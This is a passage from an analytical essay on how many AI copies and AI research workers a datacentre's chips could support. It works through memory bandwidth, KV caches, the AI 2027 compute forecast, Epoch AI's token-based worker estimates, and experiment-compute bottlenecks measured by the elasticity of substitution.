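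The ideal batch size is the one at which reading the model's weights from memory takes as long as the arithmetic, which on an H100 is about 300 copies. A smaller batch leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, while a larger one slows every copy without lowering the cost per token. An H100 takes 21 milliseconds to read a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, so each copy writes 48 tokens a second whether the chip runs one copy or 300. Going from one copy to 300 therefore raises the chip's total output from 48 tokens a second to more than 14,000.

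In practice, 300 copies would not fit. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written in a KV cache, and uses them each time it writes another. Each copy has its own cache, so batching doesn't let copies share the work of fetching it. The cache also grows with the length of the conversation. In the example, the parameters alone fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, leaving at most 10 for caches. Companies therefore spread large models over several chips, but the caches still limit the size of the batch.

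Reading is much less of a problem than writing, because a chip can process a long prompt all at once and so fetches the parameters once for thousands of tokens. Agents that read a lot of code and write little therefore use the hardware more efficiently than agents that write long chains of reasoning. However, the trend is towards more writing. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that performance depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and that reasoning models increase the demand on memory because they write more tokens for each request.

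According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), the prevailing chip design, with very fast arithmetic and many stacks of memory, is poorly suited to generating text. The paper recommends better memory and faster connections between chips. Until designs change, counts in H100-equivalents will slightly overstate how much text newer chips can generate, because a B200 has 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 but, by Dean's figures, only 2.2 times the bandwidth.

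### Fewer copies, each faster

The owner of a cluster can choose to run fewer copies at a higher speed. When several chips share a model, each fetches only part of the parameters, so every token takes less time. Jacob Steinhardt calculated that a company could make a model four times as fast by spreading it over eight times as many chips, but this would halve the chips' utilisation. By this rule, paying ten times as much per token could make a model 100 times as fast.

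Erdil found that nobody sells models that run that fast because of the delay when chips exchange data. A typical model has dozens of layers that run in sequence. Chips that share the work have to combine their partial results about four times in every layer, and each exchange takes longer with more chips. Beyond a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower.

A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, stored at two bytes per parameter, would generate about 24 tokens a second on a single H100 if it could fit. Erdil's formula implies that it would run fastest on about 26 chips, generating roughly 240 tokens a second at 2.6 times the cost per token. That is ten times the speed for less than three times the cost, much as Steinhardt's rule predicts, but spending more could not produce another tenfold increase with these chips and this design. The fastest commercial service that Erdil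 cites for Llama 3 70B, excluding one that used specialised chips, ran at about 150 tokens a second. His estimate is within a factor of two of that speed, which is encouraging because his simple model ignores long contexts and the limited capacity of the links between chips.

Extra bandwidth doesn't always bring a matching gain in speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured four Nvidia chips running models with seven to eight billion parameters, one copy at a time. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4, a much smaller chip, but it achieved only 27% of its peak bandwidth, against 81% for the L4, so it used less than four times as much. A datacentre running large models in big batches would do better, but the speed of a single copy can't be safely predicted from the specification sheet.

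Specialised hardware changes how many copies can run and how fast. The WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate made by Cerebras, keeps its data in fast memory on the chip itself. Dean lists it at $2 million to $3 million, with 5,800 times the bandwidth of an H100 but only 44 gigabytes of memory. At $2.5 million, it provides about 90 times as much bandwidth per dollar as an H100 and less than a hundredth of the memory. A company therefore starts choosing between number and speed when it orders its chips, because the WSE-3 suits running a few very fast copies, while running as many copies as possible requires memory above all.

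### The calculation in AI 2027

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 is the most detailed published attempt to estimate the number of copies from the chips' memory. He imagined a chip that a leading AI company might design for itself by 2027, with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, the bandwidth of 200 H100s (720 terabytes a second) and 17.8 terabytes of memory. He worked out how well 1,000 of these chips could run a model with 10 trillion parameters.

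At four bits each, the parameters take up 5 terabytes. Dean set aside another 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for the KV caches. He assumed an average context of 20,000 tokens and multiplied this by the size of the cache per token:

20,000 tokens × 50,000 values × 250 layers × 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 bytes = 25 gigabytes

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. The 0.1 reflects a common technique for shrinking the cache, and half a byte is four bits. Dividing 11 terabytes by 25 gigabytes gives 440 copies per chip. For each token, the chip has to fetch the parameters and all the caches, a total of 16 terabytes. It can do this 45 times a second.

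At the other extreme, Dean spread each instance of the model over ten chips and ran only ten copies on each instance. The caches are then negligible, and the ten chips together can fetch the 5.3 terabytes about 1,350 times a second.

| 1,000 chips set up for | Copies | Speed of each copy | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 440,000 | 45 tokens a second | 20 million tokens a second |
| Speed | 1,000 | 1,350 tokens a second | 1.4 million tokens a second |

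So a 30-fold gain in speed costs 99.8% of the copies and 93% of the total output.

Dean guessed that a company would settle somewhere in between. For early 2027 he projected 4,000 such chips running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. He didn't publish every step, but his method gives the same numbers if four chips share each instance. By the end of 2027, he expected 10,000 chips, accounting for 6% of the company's computing power, to run a model that had shrunk to 2 trillion parameters while becoming far more capable. His summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, but his detailed table lists only 600,000, at 430 tokens a second. That speed is consistent with the summary, since it is about 52 times the human rate of 8.3 tokens a second.

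Measured in tokens, even the 600,000 copies in the table would generate as much in a day as 93 million people think in eight hours.

The result depends heavily on context length. At 200,000 tokens instead of 20,000, each chip would hold 44 copies of the large model instead of 440. Dean's figure for memory may be wrong, because a footnote describes 360 stacks of 24 gigabytes, which add up to only 8.6 terabytes. If the footnote is right, each chip has room for about 70 copies.

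A bigger problem is that Dean counted bandwidth but not arithmetic, which is the second part of Erdil's formula. To write 20 million tokens a second with a 10-trillion-parameter model, the 1,000 chips would have to do 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, twice their eight-bit peak. If four-bit numbers double the speed, the chips could do this only at 100% utilisation, which no real system achieves. The projection for early 2027 would need 86% of the four-bit peak. The projection for the end of that year looks more plausible because the model is much smaller by then. Running 600,000 copies would need about a quarter of the four-bit peak, which is within Epoch AI's range for utilisation, and a million copies at the same speed would need 43%.

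The high-speed case has a similar weakness, because Dean assumed the connections between chips cause no delay. A model with 250 layers needs about 1,000 exchanges between chips for every token. With Erdil's estimate of the delays, ten chips would reach about 200 tokens a second instead of 1,350. Better connections could raise that speed, and a company designing its own chip would have good reason to build them.

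The forecast is best read as conditional on its scenario. The chip is hypothetical, and Dean expected AI systems to help design it. The fivefold reduction in the model's size also depends on research that the AI workers would have done earlier in 2027. Without that reduction, the same hardware would support far fewer copies at the same speed.

### What speed buys

A copy running at 50 times human speed does a working day's thinking in just under ten minutes and a working year's in about 40 hours. Fifty copies at human speed would produce the same amount of text, and would do just as well on work that divides neatly, such as checking 50 files for errors. But a long proof, or a bug whose clues emerge one at a time, has to be worked through in order, and the other 49 copies can't start a step until the steps it depends on are finished.

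Finnveden doubted that anyone could divide research finely enough to keep 23 million slow copies busy. He put most models at 10 to 100 tokens a second, and a later review of his post called 100 common for leading models. At that speed, the 7.7 million tokens a second in the earlier example support 77,000 copies, each about 12 times as fast as a person. This is more realistic than 930,000 copies at human speed, which might not fit in the cluster's memory. Finnveden also described how a model could combine the advantages of numbers and speed. It could split into ten copies that follow ten lines of thought, then read all ten results almost at once, because reading is so much faster than writing.

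Dean expected companies to favour speed more from 2028, as the benefit of each additional copy shrinks. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays would not reflect this shift, because it depends only on running time.

But speed helps only while the copy is thinking. If it has to test an idea by training a small model for six hours, it still waits six hours, so the faster it thinks, the larger the share of its time it spends waiting.

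## Counting tokens against a day of human work

The number and speed of running copies determine how much text a datacentre can produce, but models differ in how much text they need to do a job. One model may fix a bug in 100,000 tokens while another needs a million. Forecasters who count tokens therefore estimate the number of equivalent human workers by dividing the tokens the hardware can produce in a day by the tokens a model needs to do one person's daily work.

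Denain and colleagues made the best-known estimate of this kind in October 2025, for OpenAI's hardware. They called it speculative and applied it only to tasks that AI systems could already do.

### From chips to 19 trillion tokens a day

Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in two ways. The first starts from the 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used to run models, which do about 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI based its hardware figures on reports by the news site The Information, and put OpenAI's total stock at 0.8 million to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It assumed that the chips use four-bit numbers where they can and eight-bit numbers otherwise. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, the hardware could produce 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI rounded the lower figure down to 10 trillion.

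The second route starts from what people use. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. At that rate of growth, it would have reached about 4 billion by September. Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, and added a quarter for software developers who pay to use the models directly:

4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

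The two methods agree, but both are too imprecise for their agreement to mean much. A message of 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words long, far more than an ordinary chat reply, so the figure presumably includes hidden reasoning or text that the model reads. At 1,000 tokens per message, the total would be 5 trillion. Epoch AI also compared its result with Google's models, which processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, or about 32 trillion a day (Epoch AI gives 35 trillion). This comparison is also loose, because the count may include tokens the models only read.

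Epoch AI blended the two routes into one probability distribution, with a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

### Two exchange rates between tokens and people

If a person thinks 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, 19 trillion tokens equal a day's thinking by 80 million people. But Epoch AI doubted that a GPT-5 token is equivalent to a human one, so it also used a rate based on finished tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gives models software tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or between 800,000 and 8 million for an eight-hour day of human work.

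| Basis of the exchange rate | Tokens per working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR's tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI kept both rates because the right one depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Denain and colleagues wrote "tens of millions" in their one-line summary, so the estimate is easy to misquote.

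Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 7 million workers gives 2.7 million tokens per working day, which is near the middle of the METR-based range. The speed of human thought therefore seems to have little effect on the median and mostly raises the upper end of the interval.

Even the low end of the interval is 40 times the number of people at the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000, including non-research staff.

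### Hardware per worker

If 480,000 H100-equivalents support 7 million workers, each worker needs about 0.07 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent costs its owner $7,100 a year, so the computing for one worker costs less than $500 a year. Across the 90% interval, the hardware per worker ranges from less than 0.002 to 1.2 H100-equivalents.

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses prices instead and estimates that each hour of expert labour takes half an hour of H100 time. In METR's study, models did 13 hours of human work for about $80, or roughly $6 an hour, and $6 paid for about half an hour of an H100 on Amazon's cloud.

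That is about two and a half times Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's 0.07 H100-equivalents per AI worker comes to 0.2 H100-hours per human hour, because an AI worker does eight human hours of work in 24 hours of running time. Comparing against 0.07 directly mixes the units and makes the gap look sevenfold. The headline comparison by the blogger caseymilkweed has the same problem. The world's 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could supply 8 million hours of labour every hour, which caseymilkweed compared with a billion knowledge workers to get about 1%. Full-time workers work only about a quarter of the hours in a week, so the answer should be above 3%.

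The two estimates would be much further apart at a lower chip price. By the blogger's figures, Amazon was charging about $12 an hour, but OpenAI seems to have paid around $1.70 in 2025. At $1.70, $6 buys 3.5 H100-hours, which is 17 times what Epoch AI's estimate implies. Token prices also include profit and help pay for research and free users, so a calculation from prices overstates the hardware a worker needs. But the gap is large enough that Epoch AI's 0.07 could still be several times too low.

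The figure is also based on 2025 chips. The growth rates in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* imply that the average H100-equivalent could support about 1.8 times as many agents by mid-2026 as a year earlier, which would cut the hardware per worker to about 0.04 H100-equivalents.

That gain comes from a model of one kind of workload. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an agent that has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache and handles about 1,000 new ones per request. On this workload, one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips should do as much as eight H200s. When Epoch AI checked the prediction against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted figure.

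### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues repeated the calculation in September 2026 with a divisor taken from AI research tasks. They assumed that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a researcher's day of work is equivalent to 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers. To allow for error, they varied the divisor from 50,000 to 5 million tokens, which gives 2 million to 200 million researchers. The "at least millions" in their main text refers to the bottom of this range.

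Chan and colleagues' 20 million is within a factor of three of Epoch AI's 7 million because larger differences in the inputs partly offset each other. Chan and colleagues assumed about half as many tokens and a divisor less than a fifth as large. With Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens, their divisor would give 38 million researchers. Their range doesn't include uncertainty about the 10 trillion tokens, a figure that comes from the method of 2025 and is probably too low for OpenAI a year later. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* reports that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year in May 2026, although its estimate of the total ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

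The figure of 500,000 tokens comes from RE-Bench, a benchmark on which Wijk and colleagues compared AI agents with human experts at AI research. The agents wrote that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues cite the May 2025 version of the paper, so the models in it were at least 16 months old by the time of their estimate. Developers have since trained models to reason for longer before answering, so 500,000 looks low for the systems that would do the research.

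Chan and colleagues wanted the number of tokens a model needs for a task that takes a researcher eight hours, but the figure from RE-Bench counts the tokens that agents wrote when they themselves had up to eight hours. That is closer to an agent's workday, and it equals a researcher's day only if the agent achieves as much in its eight hours as the expert does.

Over eight hours, 500,000 tokens is only about 17 a second. Leading models can write several times faster, so the agents probably spent much of their time reading or waiting for programs to finish.

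### Tokens read and tokens written

The agents in RE-Bench took in far more tokens than they produced. caseymilkweed quotes the paper's averages for an eight-hour run as 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens, at a cost of about $123. Chan and colleagues counted only the output tokens. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, the 499,000 output tokens would have cost about $5, so input probably accounted for most of the $123.

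Agents read so much because they work in steps, and at each step the software sends the model the whole record of the job so far, including every file and error message. If the operator has kept the KV cache from the previous step, the chips don't have to process the old text again. Most of what agents read is old text. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85% of agents' tokens came from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A call-centre consultancy found that 96% of its own AI agents' input in September 2026 was old conversation.

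The estimate varies by a factor of almost 60 depending on how this text is counted. The table shows four ways of dividing the 10 trillion tokens by the RE-Bench averages, assuming that reading a new token takes as much compute as writing one.

| Tokens that count | Per researcher-day | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Output only, as in Chan and colleagues | 0.5 million | 20 million |
| Output and 4% of input (96% of input cached) | 1.7 million | 6 million |
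| 15% of all tokens (85% cached) | 4.4 million | 2.3 million |
| All input and output, with no caching | 29.5 million | 340,000 |

The last row is too pessimistic for a company that runs its own hardware, since it would use caching. Reading a new token also takes less hardware time than writing one, though cached text still takes up memory and bandwidth. The most reasonable choice is something like the two middle rows, which lowers the estimate to between 2 million and 6 million researchers. Epoch AI priced the tokens in METR's tasks as output, so its estimate of 7 million may need a similar correction.

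### What a completed task is worth

Both estimates count a task completed by a model as the number of hours a person would have spent on it. This may overstate how much work models do, partly because the comparisons tend to leave out failures. In the METR study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, but a company also pays for failed runs. If each attempt takes T tokens and succeeds with probability p, a finished task takes T ÷ p tokens on average. At the 35% success rate that OpenAI estimated for research tasks of four to eight hours, a finished task takes almost three times as many tokens as a single attempt, and the number of workers falls by the same factor.

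Even this assumes that another attempt has the same chance as the first, and that somebody can tell which attempts succeeded. Checking is expensive if people have to do it. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, leading models finished the work about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. Judges who didn't know which was which rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's 47.6% of the time. But the speed and cost comparison counted only the model's running time and fees, not the human effort that real work would involve.

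Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check what would have been an hour's work. One full-time checker can then keep six AI workers busy, however little their tokens cost, and 7 million AI workers would need 1.2 million checkers. AI systems could do some of the checking, but this would use more tokens and require trusting them to find one another's mistakes. Automatic tests are cheap but miss a lot. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that success on benchmarks may not make people more productive, and cite a study which found that project maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests.

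The count may also be too low. Epoch AI points out that future systems will do things no person can do, and argues that the calculation will become more meaningful as a lower bound on AI's economic impact as AI takes on more kinds of work. That seems right for the whole economy, where any valuable new product counts, but it is less clear for a research team, which also needs the work that AI still does badly.

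### Tasks that AI cannot do at any price

More hardware doesn't help with tasks that a model can't do however long it works on them. Epoch AI says that there are many such tasks, and that its figure therefore doesn't mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million employees. These tasks matter more in research than in work that comes in separate pieces, because one step the model can't do can hold up a whole project.

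Suppose AI can do a share *a* of the hours in a research project and people have to do the rest, in fixed proportion. Each human hour then needs *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) hours of AI work. Each human researcher can therefore use nine AI workers if AI can do 90% of the hours, or 99 if it can do 99%. Occupying 7 million AI workers alongside the 10,000 people at the leading companies would mean 700 for each person, so AI would have to do about 99.86% of the hours.

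The assumption of fixed proportions is too strict, since a company can choose projects that suit its AI systems and let them try many more approaches than people would. But within this simple model, the number of workers the hardware can run makes no difference until AI can do nearly everything.

There is good evidence that AI can't yet automate AI research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days. Owen and Bye of Epoch AI considered the same question in October 2026 and answered, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

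An AI that can do the separate tasks in a job may still be unable to do the whole job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher forecast when AI would complete several of their own work tasks well enough to use in practice. The researcher expected some of these successes within a few years, but didn't expect to lose the job as a result. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses a stricter definition than Epoch AI's, in which a digital employee takes a rough request, plans the work and carries on for eight hours a day, five days a week, until it is done. Under that definition, AI's reliability limits the number of digital employees before hardware does.

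Epoch AI replies that millions of AI workers could learn missing skills quickly if each learned from its own work and shared the results with the rest. This would be an advantage over people, who have to train one at a time. But it requires systems that keep learning reliably from experience after deployment, and the token calculation is not evidence that such systems will exist.

Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming, for their estimate, that AI has reached expert level and still costs about as much to run as it does today.

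### Whether today's models can stand in for expert ones

The estimate depends mostly on the assumption about how much computing the models need, because both calculations take figures from models that cannot replace a researcher and apply them to models that can. Stronger models may well need more computing. The 10-trillion-parameter model in Dean's forecast for early 2027 would take 33 to 200 times as much computing per token as Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5. If the expert-level model is that big and needs as many tokens per task, the hardware that supports 7 million workers would support only 35,000 to 210,000. A better model might need fewer tokens because it makes fewer false starts, or more if its ability comes from longer reasoning.

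A newer estimate suggests how much the choice of model matters. AI chips need fast memory, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could build with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. With the most capable models, the total is between 33 million and 171 million agents, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which is 11 to 58 times as many.

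Li and Bye converted agents into human workers using only hours worked. An agent that never stops works as many hours a week as 4.2 full-time employees, so the 1.9 billion agents are equivalent to 8 billion workers. They add that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies. Their figures therefore show how the number of agents changes with the model, but not how much research the agents would finish.

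The best reply to this objection is that high running costs don't last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. At 13-fold a year, a model that costs 33 to 200 times as much to run as GPT-5 would fall to GPT-5's cost in roughly 16 to 25 months. It would take longer on a fixed set of chips, because some of the decline comes from better hardware. On these assumptions, a datacentre would have tens or hundreds of thousands of expert-level workers when the first such model appears, and would not have millions until a year or two later.

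## Counting teams by the experiments they need

Estimates based on token counts assume that all the hardware runs AI workers and none runs the experiments they propose. Forecasters who count experiments think that thinking already takes so little compute that the workers will run out of hardware for tests long before they run out of ideas. These forecasters therefore base the number of teams on how much compute each team needs for experiments.

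### A formula for teams

Suppose a datacentre has H H100-equivalents for research. Each team has w AI workers, each worker takes i H100-equivalents to run, and the team's experiments take up another e. Then

teams = H ÷ (w × i + e)

In a datacentre with a million H100-equivalents, a team of ten workers would need 0.7 of an H100-equivalent, based on the 0.07 per worker that follow from Epoch AI's token count.

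| Experiment hardware per team | Teams | AI workers | Share of hardware that runs workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 million | 14 million | 100% |
| 64 accelerators | 15,500 | 155,000 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 accelerators | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.07% |

Sixty-four accelerators fill eight ordinary servers, a modest number for people who train language models. Giving every team that many reduces the number of teams by a factor of more than 90.

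Once teams have experiments to run, errors in the token count matter much less. The main uncertainty is then e, the computing each team needs for experiments, rather than i, the computing needed to run its AI workers. At the pessimistic end of Epoch AI's range, a worker needs 1.2 H100-equivalents, 17 times the central figure. That would reduce the number of teams with 64 accelerators each from 15,500 to about 13,200, and the number with 1,000 each by only about 1%. Even if an expert-level model took 200 times as much computing to run as today's, the datacentre could still hold about 4,900 of the smaller teams or 880 of the larger ones.

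### How much experiment hardware researchers have now

Laboratories don't publish how much experiment compute each researcher gets, so it has to be inferred from estimates of their spending. OpenAI in 2024 is the best-documented case, and the published figures for it differ by a factor of about 20.

Dean guessed that OpenAI used an average of 10,000 H100s for research experiments that year. In a separate calculation, he assumed that the company had 1,000 employees. Together, these figures would give ten H100s per employee, or 100 for a group of ten.

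A much higher figure comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether AI progress can speed itself up. It cites Josh You's estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on that research and development compute. Dean's figures imply that the company paid about $21,600 a year for each H100, so the $4.5 billion spent on experiments would have paid for about 210,000 H100s.

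*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a figure between these two, based on a report in The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training.

| Basis | Experiments as a share of experiments plus training | H100s for experiments | For ten employees | Teams in a million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
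| Dean | 9% | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Whitfill and Wu | 25% | 58,000 | 580 | 1,700 |
| You, in Cunningham and colleagues | 90% | 210,000 | 2,100 | 480 |

(The last two rows apply the shares to Epoch AI's $5 billion, and every row uses Dean's 1,000 employees.)

Much of the gap comes from how each of them defines an experiment. Dean has separate categories for large training runs and for generating synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. You's 90% covers all training that did not directly shape a released model, so it counts a huge failed run as an experiment. No team of ten would make a run of that size by itself, so the high figure includes work that belongs to the whole company. The low figure probably leaves out some real experiments.

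The employee count is also unreliable. Dean chose 1,000 as a round number to check another estimate, and some of those people would not have been researchers. If only half were, the hardware per researcher would be twice as high.

Later figures suggest that the number of H100-equivalents per person has not changed much. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. OpenAI seems to have paid $15,000 a year per H100-equivalent, so this would cover about 600,000, which fits the earlier estimate that 56% of a stock of 1.1 million went to training and experiments. If experiments still took 90% of this, they used 540,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, which would give OpenAI 2,000 to 3,000 people by Dean's count. Each would then have 180 to 270 H100-equivalents for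 experiments, compared with 210 the year before.

You's finding also seems to hold outside OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the institute's publications, reports that final training runs account for a minority of research and development spending, based on evidence that emerged when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public.

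OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that long-term research accounts for most of the company's compute and includes "hundreds of bottom-up projects" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). This allows a different rough check. If 500 projects shared half of 1.1 million H100-equivalents equally, each would have 1,100. A few large projects probably use most of that compute, so a typical one would have less.

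The same article reports that OpenAI researchers apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to validate their research. Chen rejected the article's account of the company's priorities. But if the complaints are accurate, some human teams already have more ideas than chips to test them on, and adding AI workers to those teams would leave more ideas waiting to be tested.

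### What a team could do with its chips

The size of a useful experiment gives another way to estimate e. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Epoch AI calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could train 23 models a month, each using as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Epoch AI expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. If every team needed one such run a month, the Atlanta site, then the largest datacentre in the world, would have had room for 23 teams in late 2025.

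Dean's figures put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 running at 40% utilisation with sixteen-bit numbers does about 10^21 FLOP in a month, so a GPT-4-sized run would occupy about 19,000 H100s for a month, and a GPT-3-sized run would occupy 300. A team with 64 H100s could do a fifth of a GPT-3 run each month, while a team with 1,000 could do three GPT-3 runs or a twentieth of a GPT-4 run.

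How much compute a team needs depends on its research. A team that makes a model's software run faster can often check its work on a few chips in minutes, but one that proposes a new architecture has to show that the advantage survives in a large model, and large models keep growing. Dean projected that a leading training run would use 4 × 10^27 FLOP in early 2026. A test at one two-hundredth of that size would take about as much compute as training GPT-4.

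A single value of e therefore hides how much teams' needs differ. If the owner gave half of the million H100-equivalents to teams that need 1,000 accelerators and half to teams that need one, it could run 500 of the first and about 290,000 of the second. A reader could learn almost nothing from the total about how much architecture research the datacentre could support.

### The split in AI 2027

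Dean is one of the few forecasters to say how a company would divide its chips once AI does the research. The table shows his projection for a leading company, as shares of its total computing power.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
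| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

His summary gives a looser range of 5% to 10% for running the AI researchers. He kept their share low because a company that gave them a larger one would have plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments. He called this part of his forecast "a best guess".

By late 2027, 35% of the company's 15 million H100-equivalents would be about 5.3 million for experiments. Shared among the 600,000 copies in Dean's table, that is about nine each, or 88 for a group of ten. That is close to the 64 accelerators in the example, but each copy thinks about 50 times as fast as a person. At human thinking speed, the copies are equivalent to 93 million AI workers, with 0.06 H100-equivalents each for experiments. Each OpenAI employee had ten in 2024, by Dean's figures, or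 about 180 times as many. If an AI worker needs 2.7 million tokens for a day's work, as Epoch AI's median implies, the copies are equivalent to fewer workers, and the OpenAI employee had about 16 times as many H100-equivalents as each of them.

If the million H100-equivalents in the example were split 35 to 6, each team of ten would have about four accelerators for experiments, and the datacentre could sustain about 209,000 teams. So although Dean expects experiments to become a bottleneck, his forecast still relies on AI researchers getting far more out of each experiment than people do.

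### How readily thinking can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If chips become half as expensive relative to researchers, a company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use 2^σ times as many chips per researcher. If σ is 0, the mix doesn't change. If σ is 1, the company uses twice as many chips per researcher, so the split of its spending between chips and researchers stays the same. If σ is 2.58, it uses six times as many.

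The same number determines what happens when a company gets much more of one input. A common formula for this is

output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

where K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each measured relative to its present amount, and both matter equally today. The table shows how output grows if the company adds researchers but no chips, leaving aside the effort that researchers waste by duplicating one another's work.

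| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the two are complements, and output has a ceiling however many researchers the company adds. At 0.5, the ceiling is twice the present output. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. A tenfold increase in researchers gives similar results at elasticities of 1 and 2.58, but a 10,000-fold increase, the kind that forecasts of AI workforces involve, gives results that differ by a factor of 32.

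The team formula assumes an elasticity of zero, since every team needs e accelerators and can't make up for missing ones by thinking harder. If the true elasticity is well above 1, the owner can choose e, for example by giving each team four accelerators instead of 64 and letting the workers think longer about which tests to run.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity, σ, from the behaviour of four companies. As computing has become cheaper relative to researchers' wages, these companies have changed how much of it they use per employee, and σ is by definition the size of that response.

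They had data up to 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). They count 27 observations, each for one company in one year, though the periods they list add up to 25. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, estimates of training compute from Epoch AI, and chip prices from cloud rental rates. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites.

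The first model treats labour and raw computing power as the inputs to research. It gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using far more of it per employee.

Their second model replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, the same chips can run fewer such experiments, so the price of one experiment rose faster than wages even while the price of computing fell. The model gave an elasticity of substitution between experiments and labour of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

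With the same data, one model implies that 100 times as many researchers would raise output about 35-fold, while the other implies that they would add nothing. Even with Whitfill and Wu's wider measure of error, the first estimate stays above 1 and the second stays below it. But the data cover only four companies, so the measures of error are themselves unreliable.

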